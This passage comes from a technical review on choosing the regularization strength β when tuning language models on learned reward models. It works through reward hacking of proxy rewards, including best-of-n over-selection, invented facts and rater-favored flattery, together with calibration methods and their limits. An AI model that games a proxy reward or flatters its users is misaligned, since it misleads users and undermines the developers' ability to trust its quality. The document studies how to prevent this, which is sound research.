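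With many prompts, the developer should compute the covariance among responses to the same prompt and then average over prompts. Every answer to an easy question may get high scores of both kinds, which would raise a covariance pooled across prompts without helping to choose between answers.

### HedgeTune

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm based on this condition. HedgeTune sets the strength of methods that select among a model's responses without changing the model. It covers best-of-n, which keeps the response with the highest proxy reward, and soft best-of-n, which picks a response at random but favors higher-scoring ones. It also covers the paper's new method, best-of-Poisson, which draws one response plus a random number of others, with mean μ, and keeps the highest-scoring one.

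Best-of-n can only change its strength in whole steps, and soft best-of-n has two settings to tune. Best-of-Poisson has one continuous setting, μ. At the same average proxy reward, Best-of-Poisson's divergence from the reference model exceeds that of π* by at most 0.007, so choosing μ is almost the same as choosing β. This result assumes that proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which HedgeTune ensures by replacing each score with its percentile u among the reference model's responses.

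The algorithm then estimates the true reward g(u) at each percentile and solves for the setting where more selection stops helping. For π* the condition is Cov(g, u) = 0. For best-of-n it is

∫ g(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0, integrated from 0 to 1.

In one of the paper's examples, g(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the true reward peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. With the peak scaled to 1, the average true reward is 0.19 for a single response, 0.68 for the best of 12 or 13, and 0.32 for the best of 80. The condition gives n ≈ 12.5.

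Percentiles put rewards on a common scale and cap them, so a rare response with an enormous score can't dominate. But a developer can't reuse a β chosen for percentiles with raw scores.

In their most realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger gold reward model, with and without 25% label noise. They then used the proxies to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the gold reward rose and then fell, they could find the peak, and soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature stayed near it as n grew. In some runs, selecting by the proxy lowered the gold reward from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. They also report that the approach worked with 8-billion-parameter reward models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, another set of difficult questions. But the 800-prompt test had about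 ten million gold scores, so it doesn't show that a few hundred would be enough.

For best-of-n, the true reward can have more than one peak or trough as n grows, although the paper claims to prove that it can't. Suppose a response has a true reward of 1 if its proxy reward is between the 80th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward rises to 0.51 at n = 9, falls to 0.09 around n = 80, and reaches 0.63 at n = 1,000. The proof is wrong because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. Khalaf and colleagues themselves saw runs in which the gold reward fell or stayed flat and then suddenly rose. The condition also holds at a trough, so it is safer to estimate the true reward over the whole range than to solve for a single point.

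### Fitting more than one weight

Trusted judgments can set more than β. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give the reference model a power of its own:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^a × exp(b r(y)).

Here b corresponds to 1/β, and ordinary tuning fixes a at 1. The method samples candidate responses from the reference model, scores them with the true reward, and adjusts a and b by gradient ascent to maximize the average true reward. The product can also include additional reward models or language models, each with its own weight, which may be negative.

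The second weight can help a lot. In the three-response example, no value of b gives a true reward above 1.36 when a = 1, but a = b = 3 gives 1.98. The polished answer's rarity in the reference model and its high score then both count three times. This is the same as tuning at β = 1 and then sampling whole responses at a temperature of 1/3. Larger weights would do better still, and the optimum is infinite. Wang and colleagues therefore offer an optional penalty on large weights.

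Wang and colleagues first tested the method on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, many with pictures. They calibrated on 200 questions and tested on 4,041 others. The reference model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 63.4% correctly when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. They paired it with an artificial reward whose accuracy they could control, and the fitted combination generally did better than either alone. They also tried fixing a at 1 and requiring b, the reward's weight, to be zero or above, which they describe as essentially HedgeTune. In that version, b fell to zero when the reward was right 40% of the time or less, roughly the rate for guessing. Allowing a negative b made even a bad reward useful, because the answers it favored were usually wrong.

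In the second test, they pooled four small language models on school math problems, again calibrating on 200 examples. When Gemma 3 1B (43.7% accurate) supplied the candidates, the method gave a weight of 33.9 to the likelihoods from Phi-3.5 Mini (81.5% accurate) and a weight near zero to Gemma's own. The pool usually did better than choosing by any one model's likelihoods or by their unweighted sum. When Phi-3.5 Mini supplied the candidates, all the methods scored within a few points of one another.

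Pooling works less well when models make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues analyze yes-or-no questions and m equally good models. Each model's log-odds for the right answer average 1, with standard deviation σ, and any two models have correlation ρ. The best possible accuracy is

Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2, one model is right 69% of the time and ten independent models 94%. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 reach only 75%, and no number of them can exceed 76%. Reward models trained on votes from the same raters share those raters' biases, so adding more of them is a poor substitute for trusted judgments.

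### Many values of β from one tuned model

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid retraining for each β by using the same identity as DPO, that log(π_β/π_ref) equals r/β plus a constant, where π_β is the optimal model at β. Multiplying that log-ratio by λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ, so

π_{β/λ}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [π_β(y)/π_ref(y)]^λ.

Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, λ = 1 gives the tuned model, and λ = 2 gives the model for half the original β. The formula is exact for whole responses if training reached its optimum, but the method applies it one token at a time, adding λ times the tuned model's logits (the scores that determine its token probabilities) to (1 − λ) times the reference model's.

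This shortcut is exact only at λ = 0 and λ = 1, because at other values each token's weight should also depend on everything that might follow it. Liu, Guo and colleagues give no bound on the error, and it can be large. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin a detailed answer or a brief one. Detailed answers are equally likely to turn out well, with a reward of 2, or badly, with a reward of 0, and brief ones always receive 1.5. The table starts from a model tuned at β = 1 and shows how often responses begin as detailed answers.

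| λ | Resulting β | Exact | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 47% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 58% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99% | 34% |

At a low β, the exact model begins a detailed answer because it will almost certainly finish it well. The shortcut chooses its opening using the model at β = 1, which still finishes some detailed answers badly.

The shortcut worked better than this in a test on Reddit summaries. Liu, Guo and colleagues tuned a model at β = 0.1, used λ to imitate β values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and had a larger model judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates were close to those of models retrained at each β, and both sets of results favored a β below 0.1. But the gap between the two approaches widened as λ grew when measured by how often a model gives the preferred summary a higher probability per token. On other tasks, the text became incoherent at λ = 5 or 10.

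Combining two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to find promising values of β, then retraining only at those values. Since errors grow mainly above λ = 1, it seems sensible to tune the first model at a fairly small β and search upward, provided the first run doesn't collapse.

A developer can also reweight responses from the reference model by exp(r/β) instead of training a tuned model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this to measure the gold reward at different regularization strengths. The method is practical only at moderate values of β, because at small β the estimate depends on responses that rarely appear in the sample.

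### How many judgments are enough?

A win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 judged prompts and 3.1 points with 256. Small samples are common. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tests β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, scoring responses to 512 prompts with a gold reward model and using a language model as judge on 256. A 52% win rate would need about 2,500 head-to-head judgments to be two standard errors above 50%. Such precision is often unnecessary because the true reward is nearly flat around its peak. In the three-response example, using β = 1 instead of 0.88 lowers the true reward by only 0.01.

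Missing a rare fault is more dangerous. If the developer labels 100 responses from the reference model, there is a 37% chance that none is the polished answer. The true and proxy rewards then agree on the whole sample, so the estimated best β is zero. At that setting, the model always gives the polished answer. If the developer instead labels 20 responses from a model tuned at β = 0.5, there is a 97% chance that at least one is the polished answer. The developer should start with a large β, lower it in steps, label new responses at each step, and stop when the covariance turns negative. Decoding-time realignment can generate those responses with little compute.

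A fault may also affect only certain prompts. If it affects 1% of prompts, a set of 200 calibration prompts will include none of them 13% of the time. If it affects 0.1%, the set will include none of them 82% of the time, however many responses the developer labels for each prompt. For a fixed number of labels, covering many prompts with a few responses each is better, though estimating the covariance takes at least two responses per prompt.

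Small samples also give noisy estimates of the divergence from the reference model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) recommends clipping extreme log-ratios, and clipping more of them when samples are scarce. Clipping reduces the noise but introduces a systematic error that more data won't remove.

Even a perfectly chosen β gives only the best result that a particular reward model allows. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measures how the highest gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The gain grew in line with √log M, which is only 41% larger at a million comparisons than at a thousand.

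### New prompts and further training

Wang and colleagues calibrated and tested on questions from the same benchmark, so their results don't show whether the weights would suit other tasks. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that the effect of β differed between tasks for Zephyr-7b, a chat model tuned at β = 0.1. Retraining it at β = 0.2 lowered its score on a conversation test only slightly, from 7.37 to 7.23 out of 10, but preserved more of its math ability.

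A change in the mix of prompts can matter much more than this. Suppose the polished answer contains an invented fact on 10% of the calibration prompts and deserves its score of 3 on the rest. The best β is then as close to zero as possible, and the average true reward is 2.3. If the polished answer contains an invented fact on half of the users' prompts, the same model averages −0.5, while β = 0.66 would have given 1.63. Decoding-time realignment allows a different β for each kind of prompt, but the developer must know which kind each prompt is.

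The chosen β also applies to only one round of tuning. At the optimum the covariance is zero, so another round on the same reward, with the tuned model as the new reference, does not improve the true reward at first and then lowers it. In the three-response example, two rounds at β = 0.88 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.44, and the second round lowers the true reward from 1.36 to 0.79.

Real training doesn't follow this theory exactly. Ackermann and colleagues compared resetting the reference model with keeping the original one and lowering β on a schedule that should lead to the same optimum. The schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than the resets. They suggest that a reset keeps the model near responses on which the reward model has proved reliable. A developer who plans several rounds should therefore use the trusted judgments to choose the number of rounds as well as β.

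### When the judges miss the fault

If the judges make exactly the same mistakes as the proxy reward, their scores equal r. The covariance is then the variance of r, which is never negative, so the criterion always selects the smallest possible β. The next table shows the results for judges who detect the invented fact in the polished answer only some of the time and otherwise give the answer a score of 3.

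| Judges detect the invented fact | Chosen β | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| 50% of the time | 0.66 | 1.29 |
| 20% of the time | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 10% of the time | As small as possible | −4 |

Judges who miss half the inventions still lead to a good choice of β. The method fails when they detect one in seven or fewer, because the polished answer's average score is then at least as high as the careful answer's. Collecting more judgments of the same quality doesn't help, since it only makes the estimate of the wrong average more precise. A developer whose judges detect 10% of inventions would do better to have them check fewer responses more thoroughly, because detecting 20% would raise the true reward from −4 to 0.84.

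## Can β be set from the feedback alone?

Trusted judgments are expensive, and a developer may have only the comparisons. Statisticians choose the learning rate η from the same data they analyze, so their methods might also be usable for choosing β. Zafar and Nicholls searched the literature in 2024 and found no methods substantially different from those they review, which include SafeBayes and bootstrap calibration. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to use any of these on a language model's reward model, so the three designs that follow are proposals.

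### Three methods carried over to comparisons

Each design needs a posterior over reward functions, and computing one for all the weights of a large network would take too much computation. It takes less to fix the lower layers, which turn a response into a list of numbers called features, and put the posterior only on the last layer, which combines the features into a score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model is then a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. Fixing the lower layers ignores uncertainty about the features.

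| Method | Parameter | Data | Target | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Last-layer weights | Successive batches of comparisons | The reward function with the lowest expected log-loss | About 80 fits for 10 batches and 8 rates |
| Coverage calibration | The score gap of a chosen pair | Datasets resampled by rater | 95% intervals that contain the gap 95% of the time | 2,000 fits for 200 datasets and 10 rates |
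| Information matching | Last-layer weights | Real comparisons, and others simulated from the fitted model | Equal information from a real and a simulated comparison | One fit, plus the simulation |

In the SafeBayes design, the developer picks the rate at which reward functions drawn from the posterior have the lowest average log-loss on new batches. This would miss a common fault. In the earlier example, 20 raters each vote five times on the same pair and never change their vote, so the right rate is 0.2. With a vague prior, raising the rate η narrows the posterior for the score gap but hardly moves its center. Because the log-loss curves upward in the gap, a narrower posterior with the same center has a lower average loss, so SafeBayes selects the largest rate on its grid, normally 1. It would choose a lower rate only where the prior affects the predictions, as in the regression with 50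 covariates. A last layer with thousands of features and few comparisons might be another such case.

Coverage calibration suits repeated votes better. The developer resamples whole raters and adjusts η until the intervals have the right coverage. Researchers who rank language models already do part of this. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) computes Bradley–Terry scores for whole models from users' votes, and its simulations show that bootstrap and sandwich intervals are often indistinguishable by eye. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests language models as judges, uses sandwich errors that allow for related results within a cluster. Both papers correct the intervals without a learning rate, but the correction can be converted into one. If the corrected standard error is 1.5 times the ordinary one, the matching learning rate is 1/1.5², or about 0.44.

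The choice of cluster can determine whether a misfit shows up. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models give much the same score gaps to pairs whether raters agree or disagree on them. Suppose raters split 95/5 on half the pairs and 65/35 on the other half, and the reward model predicts 80/20 for all of them. With one vote per pair, the votes vary exactly as much as an 80/20 model predicts, so the calibrated rate is 1. With three votes per pair, and each pair treated as a cluster, the rate falls to 0.78. But *Diverging Preferences* notes that developers usually reduce several raters' labels to a majority vote before training, which discards the information this calculation needs.

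Holmes and Walker's version of information matching is useless for comparisons. It measures information by the squared slope of the log-likelihood, averaged over the prior. Most priors treat a reward function r and its negative −r as equally likely. Under such a prior, a vote for A has the same average squared slope as a vote for B. Real and simulated votes on the same pairs therefore always carry equal information, and the formula gives η = 1 however the raters behaved.

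### Inferring how consistent the raters are

Roboticists have come closest to trying this. They often assume that a person chooses among a robot's possible movements with probabilities proportional to exp(b × reward), where b measures how consistently the person picks the better option. Many of their papers call this coefficient β, but it describes the person rather than a penalty. They usually fix b in advance.

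*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) infers b together with the reward. In its example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries a cup close to the table, but the robot has no concept of distance from the table. No reward it can represent explains the pushes, so b is low for every candidate reward and the robot learns little from the pushes. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), when b falls below a threshold, the robot stops updating its reward and starts learning a new feature, which repairs the model instead of giving the feedback less weight.

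Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot's candidate rewards may explain a person's input fairly well even when none of them captures what the person wants, in which case misspecification looks like slight noise. They expect this to happen more often with a richer set of candidate rewards. A reward model built on a language model can represent an enormous range of rewards, so a low b would probably be a weaker signal of misspecification for such a model.

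Comparisons alone also don't determine b, since doubling b and halving every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds the same ambiguity in label accuracy, which depends on the raters' ability multiplied by the spread of quality among the responses. When the square of this product is 4, raters label about 78% of pairs correctly, whether they are careful and comparing similar responses or careless and comparing very different ones. With several raters, the data can show their relative consistency. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models each annotator with a coefficient from 0 for random labels to 1 for full commitment, but the value of 1 is a convention.

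An analyst can fix the scale by restricting the reward. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the reward's weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1, which gives the temperature, 1/b, a definite value. The paper proves that the posterior then concentrates on a single pseudo-true combination of weights and temperature, even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The temperature therefore describes how predictable the raters are, not whether they are right.

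Information from outside the feedback can also set the scale. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) estimates b by telling people which reward to pursue and observing how well they pursue it. In simulated navigation tasks, an estimate from four known rewards with five queries each beat the default of b = 1, especially when the simulated person made many mistakes. Overestimating b did much more harm than underestimating it. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any b, but if they choose wrongly, the true reward's likelihood falls exponentially as b rises. Raters could similarly judge some answers of known quality, though establishing that quality would itself require trusted judgments.

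### From the learning rate to β

Where the statistical methods work, they set η for the reward's parameters, and this determines the uncertainty about the reward. The formula for π* has no term for that uncertainty. We can add one by using a distributional reward model, which gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the single number that should then replace the reward during tuning in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

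For their cautious version, they imagine an adversary who can replace the reward's distribution p with a worse one, Q, at a cost of β KL(Q ‖ p). The worst case is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over p. As β grows, this approaches the average reward, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest possible reward. If the uncertainty is Gaussian with mean μ and variance s², it equals μ − s²/(2β).

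With plentiful data and a weak prior, a learning rate of η changes s² to about s²/η. Putting the two results together gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(μ/β − s²/(2ηβ²)).

For example, of the 20 raters with five votes each, 18 prefer A to B, so the best-fitting gap is 2.2. Its variance is 0.11 if the votes count as independent, and 0.56 at the correct rate of 0.2. Suppose B is a standard response with a known reward of 0. The table shows how much tuning multiplies A's odds against B.

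| β | No caution | Caution, η = 1 | Caution, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 81 | 65 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 6,561 | 2,700 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 billion | 13 million | 0.003 |

At β = 1, calibrating η makes only a modest difference. At β = 0.1, it makes the model avoid A, although 90% of the raters prefer A. Lowering β strengthens the caution faster than the reward, and A's odds peak at β = s²/(ηΔ), where Δ is the score gap, which is about 0.25 here. A developer could compute this value from the comparisons alone and use it as a lower limit on β, although nobody seems to have tested such a rule.

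The limit has serious weaknesses. It differs from response to response, so it doesn't give one β for a whole dataset. It also depends on which response's reward is treated as known. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the developer could just as well fix A's reward and treat B's as uncertain. The penalty would then fall on B, and more caution would raise A's odds. Measuring every reward against the average reward of the reference model's responses would be less arbitrary. Finally, the limit exists only because the same β appears in the tuning penalty and in the adversary's cost. Hahami and colleagues set these two coefficients equal for simplicity, but note that they have distinct roles and need not be equal. If they are separate, the comparisons supply s²/η, and the developer still has to choose both coefficients.

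The caution also doesn't come from Bayes' rule. If exp(r/β) is the probability that a response passes a test, as in the Bayesian interpretation of tuning, then averaging over the uncertainty gives a reward of β log E[exp(r/β)]. In the Gaussian case this is μ + s²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the reward. At β = 1, lowering η from 1 to 0.2 would increase A's odds from 9.5 to 12, so discounting the votes would increase their effect on the model. Anyone who wants discounting to make tuning more conservative needs a separate reason for caution.

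Tuning β may not be enough when some responses are rarely compared. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct a problem with three responses in which a poor one appears in a single comparison and wins by luck. With a probability of at least 10%, DPO then falls short of the best available model by more than 0.15, on rewards between 0 and 1, for every β and however many comparisons cover the other responses. A penalty on uncertainty targets the poorly covered response directly.

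The size of that penalty is hard to get right. Developers often estimate s² from the disagreement among a few separately trained reward models, and with five models the estimate has a relative error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues observe that the coefficient on this variance, which developers normally tune, may be compensating for the estimate's miscalibration. If theory fixes the coefficient at 1/(2β), the estimate itself must be well calibrated, and a well-chosen η could help with that.

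### Keeping only the comparisons on which raters agree

Developers can change the effective β without touching it, simply by cleaning their data. Suppose S independent raters judge each pair, and the developer keeps the pair only if they all agree. If each rater prefers A with probability p = σ(Δ), then all of them choose A with probability p^S and all choose B with probability (1 − p)^S. Among the pairs that survive, the odds in favor of A are

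(p/(1 − p))^S = e^(SΔ),

so the preference probability is σ(SΔ). With p = 0.7 and S = 3, it rises from 0.7 to 0.93, and the fitted score gap rises from 0.85 to 2.54.

Filtering multiplies every score gap by S, so tuning on the filtered data at β gives the same optimum as tuning on the unfiltered data at β/S. A developer who filters with three raters and sets β to 0.3 is in effect using 0.1. To undo the change, the developer can multiply β by S or fit σ(SΔ) instead of σ(Δ). Raising the likelihood to a power η doesn't help, because without the discarded items the best-fitting gap for a well-covered pair is 2.54 at every η. A power of S was correct in the earlier account of cold posteriors because the discarded items also counted as evidence there.

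Calibration wouldn't reveal the filtering either, because the Bradley–Terry model fits the surviving pairs as well as it fitted the originals. The filter also amplifies any bias the raters share. If 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, the flattering answer wins 77% of the comparisons that survive a three-rater filter and 88% of those that survive a five-rater filter.

Majority voting has a milder effect. With three raters and p = 0.7, the majority prefers A 78% of the time, which multiplies the gap by about 1.5. The factor changes somewhat with p, so no single correction to β is exact. A developer can avoid the problem by training on the share of raters who preferred each response, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls a soft preference label. With p = 0.7, the share preferring A averages 0.7, so the scale stays the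 same.

### A separate strength for each comparison or token

Several recent methods adjust how much individual pieces of evidence count. They differ in where the adjustment enters and in what determines its size.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) asks raters how strongly they prefer a response and multiplies each comparison's loss by the answer, so a strong preference can count three times as much as a slight one. This raises each comparison's likelihood to the power of its weight, in effect giving each comparison its own η. Unlike a single η, these weights can change the best-fitting gap. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer a flattering answer and 40% strongly prefer an honest one. Unweighted, the gap is 0.41 in favor of flattery. With weights of 1 and 3, it becomes 0.69 in favor of honesty. The extra information comes from the raters, but it helps only if those who prefer flattery do so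 less strongly than those who prefer honesty.

SP²DPO, from He and colleagues, instead gives each comparison its own β inside the DPO loss. Language models estimate the size of the difference between the two responses and their confidence that the recorded preference is justified. The product of these estimates sets β between 0.03 and 0.3. He and colleagues prove that no fixed weights on the losses can reproduce this, because β also changes how quickly a comparison stops influencing training. At first, a comparison with β = 0.3 pushes the model ten times as hard as one with β = 0.03. Once the two responses' log-ratios differ by about 10, the one with the smaller β pushes harder. A larger β therefore gives a comparison involving a clear factual error more influence early in training but less later.

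He and colleagues applied the method to about 60,000 comparisons, using three annotator models with three prompts each. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, their default schedule scored slightly below DPO with the best of three fixed coefficients.

| Model tuned | Random β for each pair | SP²DPO, default | DPO, best fixed β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.4 | 41.0 | 41.1 |
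| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 | 34.2 | 34.8 |

The annotations contain useful information, since coefficients based on them beat random ones every time, and the default schedule doesn't need a separate sweep for each model. Other versions of the schedule beat DPO on two of four models, but He and colleagues picked those versions by their scores on the same benchmark. The coefficients also don't come from the feedback alone, because the annotators give a second opinion on each pair, and they may share the raters' biases.

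*LEGO-OPD* (Shin, Chang and Ye, 2026) comes closer to setting the strength of evidence automatically. The method trains a small model to reason about images by imitating a combination of two larger ones. A language model supplies the prior for the next token, and a vision model supplies the evidence, which is the ratio of its predictions with and without the image. This ratio is raised to a power α, which plays the role of 1/β. For each token, the method chooses α so that the combined prediction's KL divergence from the prior equals the KL divergence the image produced in the vision model's own prediction, scaled by a multiplier ρ.

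With fixed values of α = 1, 2 and 4, the student's average scores on visual reasoning were 42.4, 43.2 and 41.6. With the adaptive rule and ρ = 1, 2 and 4, they were 45.8, 46.3 and 46.2. The adaptive rule gave higher scores, and they varied less with its remaining setting, ρ, than the fixed-value scores did with α.

The rule relies on the earlier approximation that, for small changes, the divergence of π* from the reference model is about Var(r)/(2β²). A developer who wants a divergence of D can therefore set β = √(Var(r)/(2D)). Shin and colleagues get a natural value for D from the vision model's reaction to the image, but comparisons contain nothing similar. The developer therefore has to choose D, just as someone has to choose the target for Ziegler and colleagues' controller.

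In forecasting, the weight given to evidence can be set using real outcomes. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) has a language model rate how typical each search result would be if an event were going to happen and if it weren't. The forecast adds up the resulting log-odds and multiplies the sum by a coefficient that discounts it, because search results often repeat one another. The coefficient was 0.35 for the best version of the method. When the model rated each result without seeing the earlier evidence, the best value was only 0.05. Murphy found these values by comparing forecasts with the real outcomes of 80 questions, not from the search results alone. Even with the best coefficient, this explicit updating was less accurate than letting the language model revise its probability directly.

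Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, use a power for another purpose. They train several small sets of additional weights on top of one language model, for ordinary fine-tuning or for preferences, and let the sets specialize when the data conflict. With Q as the distribution over the weights θ, the loss on each example is

−(1/α) log E_Q[p_θ(y|x)^α],

plus λ times the divergence of Q from a prior. As α approaches zero, the solution becomes a power posterior with η = 1/λ. At α = 1, only the quality of the averaged prediction matters, as in McLatchie and colleagues' predictively oriented posteriors.

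Cordero-Encinar and colleagues derive the α above which spreading over many sets of weights works better than settling on one. With one parameter, this threshold equals J/K, the ratio of curvature to slope variance that also gives the calibrated learning rate. Both are 0.25 in the example of 100 measurements. The data can therefore show when a single reward function isn't enough, but this use of the diagnostics doesn't involve β. The divergence in this objective is between distributions over weights, so λ doesn't set β either.

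### Why consistent flattery goes unnoticed

All of these diagnostics detect a mismatch between the feedback and its statistical model, and there may be none. Suppose every rater prefers a flattering answer to an honest one 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. A score difference of 1.39 describes the votes perfectly, so coverage calibration gives η = 1 in large samples. SafeBayes with a vague prior selects the largest value in its grid. Information matching gives η = 1, as it always does for comparisons. The robots' consistency coefficient would not reveal a problem, and separately trained reward models would agree with one another.

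A better diagnostic wouldn't help, because the same votes could come from two opposite cases. In one, the raters judge quality accurately and the flattering answer is better by 1.39. In the other, the honest answer is better by 1, and the raters add 2.39 points for flattery. The table shows the average true reward if the reference model favors neither answer and the worse answer has a true reward of 0.

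| What is true | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flattering answer is better by 1.39 | 0.69 | 1.11 | 1.39 |
| The honest answer is better by 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

In the first case β should be as small as possible, and in the second the developer shouldn't tune at all. Any rule that uses only the votes must give the same β in both cases. More votes reduce the statistical uncertainty in that β without making it any more likely to be right. If some raters dislike flattery, the data may show that raters disagree, but not which group is right.

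An estimate of η = 1 is therefore no reason to lower β. It means the votes are about as informative as the model assumes, but it does not show what they measure.

The best reply is that discounting can help without detecting flattery. Suppose raters overall are evenly split between two responses, but only three of them see the pair. There is a 25% chance that all three prefer the same one. If they do, and each votes five times, the dataset contains 15 votes to none. With a standard normal prior on the score gap, the most probable gap is 1.92 at η = 1, and at β = 1 the tuned model gives the favored response 87% of the time. At the calibrated rate of η = 0.2, the gap is 0.88 and the share falls to 71%. The correct share is 50%, so discounting removes a little under half of the error. The developer needs a record of who cast each vote, but no trusted judgments.

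Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, show how far such gains can go when the preference model is wrong. They split the tuned model's expected loss of reward into two main terms: the loss at the pseudo-true parameter, which more data can't remove, and a term proportional to the variance of the estimate. Their method reduces the variance with a second, more flexible preference model. On a public dataset of helpful and harmless responses, evaluators preferred its output to the baselines' 77–81% of the time. Discounting toward a sensible prior also reduces the variance, but adds some bias. Neither approach removes the first term. If the calculation takes the true reward to be the one that explains the raters' choices, neither term includes the error from raters consistently favoring flattery.
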